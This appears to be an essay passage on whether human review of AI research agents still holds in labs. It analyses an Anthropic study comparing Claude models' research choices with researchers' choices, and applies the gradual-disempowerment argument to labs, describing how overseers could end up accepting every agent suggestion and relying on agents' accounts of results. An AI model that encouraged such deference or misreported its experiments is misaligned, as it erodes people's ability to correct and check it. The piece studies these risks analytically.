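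Slow review can seriously delay one line of work without reducing a lab's total output. An agent that repeats the 12-hour learning-rate test, using each result to choose the next version, can finish 14 tests in a week, but only eight if it waits eight hours for a person's approval each time. On a crowded cluster, the scheduler gives the 64 chips to another job during each wait. With more than five proposals for every place, the cluster still completes just as many experiments. A lab that is short of chips therefore has more room for human choice than a lab with chips to spare.

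That defence holds only if people choose at least as well as agents. If agents choose better, human selection lowers the quality of the 750 experiments that run, even if it takes no time.

### Anthropic's test of research judgement

In June 2026 Anthropic published the most direct evidence on this question. It reviewed real sessions from January to March in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments where the researcher followed a direction that led away from the answer before the work got back on track.

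Anthropic gave several Claude models a researcher's session up to a given point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

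Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had turned out badly, which gives almost any sensible second opinion an advantage. The numbers therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic itself says the comparison is not like for like. The fair comparison would be with another researcher who saw the same session up to the same point, but Anthropic reports no such test.

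According to a footnote, at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic included this comparison to check whether the judge simply favoured Claude, and evidently it didn't.

The two results allow a rough calculation. Let p be the share of a researcher's decisions that resemble the detours, and treat all the others as strong. If the model made every decision, its step would be the better one in this share of cases:

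0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This reaches one half only when p is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go astray at more than two thirds of their decisions for Mythos Preview to do as well as they do. If they go astray a fifth of the time, the model's step is better in 29% of cases. Many real decisions fall between the two groups, so the true figure could be quite different, but the 64% alone is a very misleading guide to it.

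The sample is also small, at only 129 moments, so chance could have affected the results. The 95% range is roughly 56 to 72% for Mythos Preview and 42 to 60% for Opus 4.5. Both models faced the same moments, so the improvement is somewhat more reliable than the overlapping ranges suggest. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge was comparing a human step with known consequences to a proposal whose problems had no chance to appear.

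The decisions were also small, such as choosing the next step in diagnosing a crashed run, rather than deciding whether a learning-rate test or a safety experiment deserves 768 GPU-hours. Anthropic believes people still have the advantage in research taste, including choosing problems and sensing when to give up.

The large gain of thirteen points in about five months matters more than the level reached, and the labs have had stronger models since. Chan and colleagues cite further evidence from a 2025 experiment by Wen and others, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic suggests that taste may turn out to be like explaining jokes, which models failed at for a time and then learned.

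If that happens, people will find it hard to decide when to overrule an agent. The models did best where the researchers did worst, so a combination of the two could beat either. But a researcher pursuing an unproductive direction usually believes it's the right one. Without some independent sign of when the agent is wrong, someone who knows it's right most of the time has good reason to accept every suggestion, and their right to refuse would then have no practical effect.

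### Gradual disempowerment

People can lose control over which experiments run without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and they need human labour and thought to function, which limits how far they can stray from what people will tolerate. If AI replaces that labour, the limit disappears and deliberate steering weakens, even if no AI system seeks power.

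Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the economy, culture and the state, but mention that a similar argument could apply to research. A lab that depends on researchers has to persuade them. A researcher who thinks an experiment is pointless or dangerous can put it off, complain to colleagues or resign, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. Researchers have this informal power because the lab needs them to do the work, and they lose it if agents will run the experiment without them.

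Two other parts of the argument also apply well to labs. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI is about to take over. A junior researcher who has never debugged a failed run will find it hard to judge an agent's account of one. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Kulveit and colleagues also think that rising prosperity could hide people's loss of influence. In a lab, signs of success such as more experiments, lower error and faster releases could hide it in the same way.

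*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they share the assumption that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold inside a lab. OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 interrupted its most advanced work for weeks, and an accident or a scandal could lead other companies to take decisions back from agents.

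A second objection is that the theory, as an account of who loses power, fits researchers much better than their bosses. Executives control a lab because the company owns or rents the chips and the law lets them decide how to use those chips, not because they do the research, and agents don't change that. This is only partly reassuring because, as Chan and colleagues point out, if a lab needs far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could end up with a handful of people who face few checks. Those people would set the aims and could stop any job, but they would rely on agents to tell them what the experiments had found.

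A lab could slow the loss of skill by reserving some chips for experiments that people design, run and analyse themselves. On the invented cluster, 100 human jobs a day would use 13% of the GPU-hours. The lab would lose less than 13% of its research progress if people's experiments are nearly as good as the agents', and more if they are much worse. It would find out which by comparing the two.
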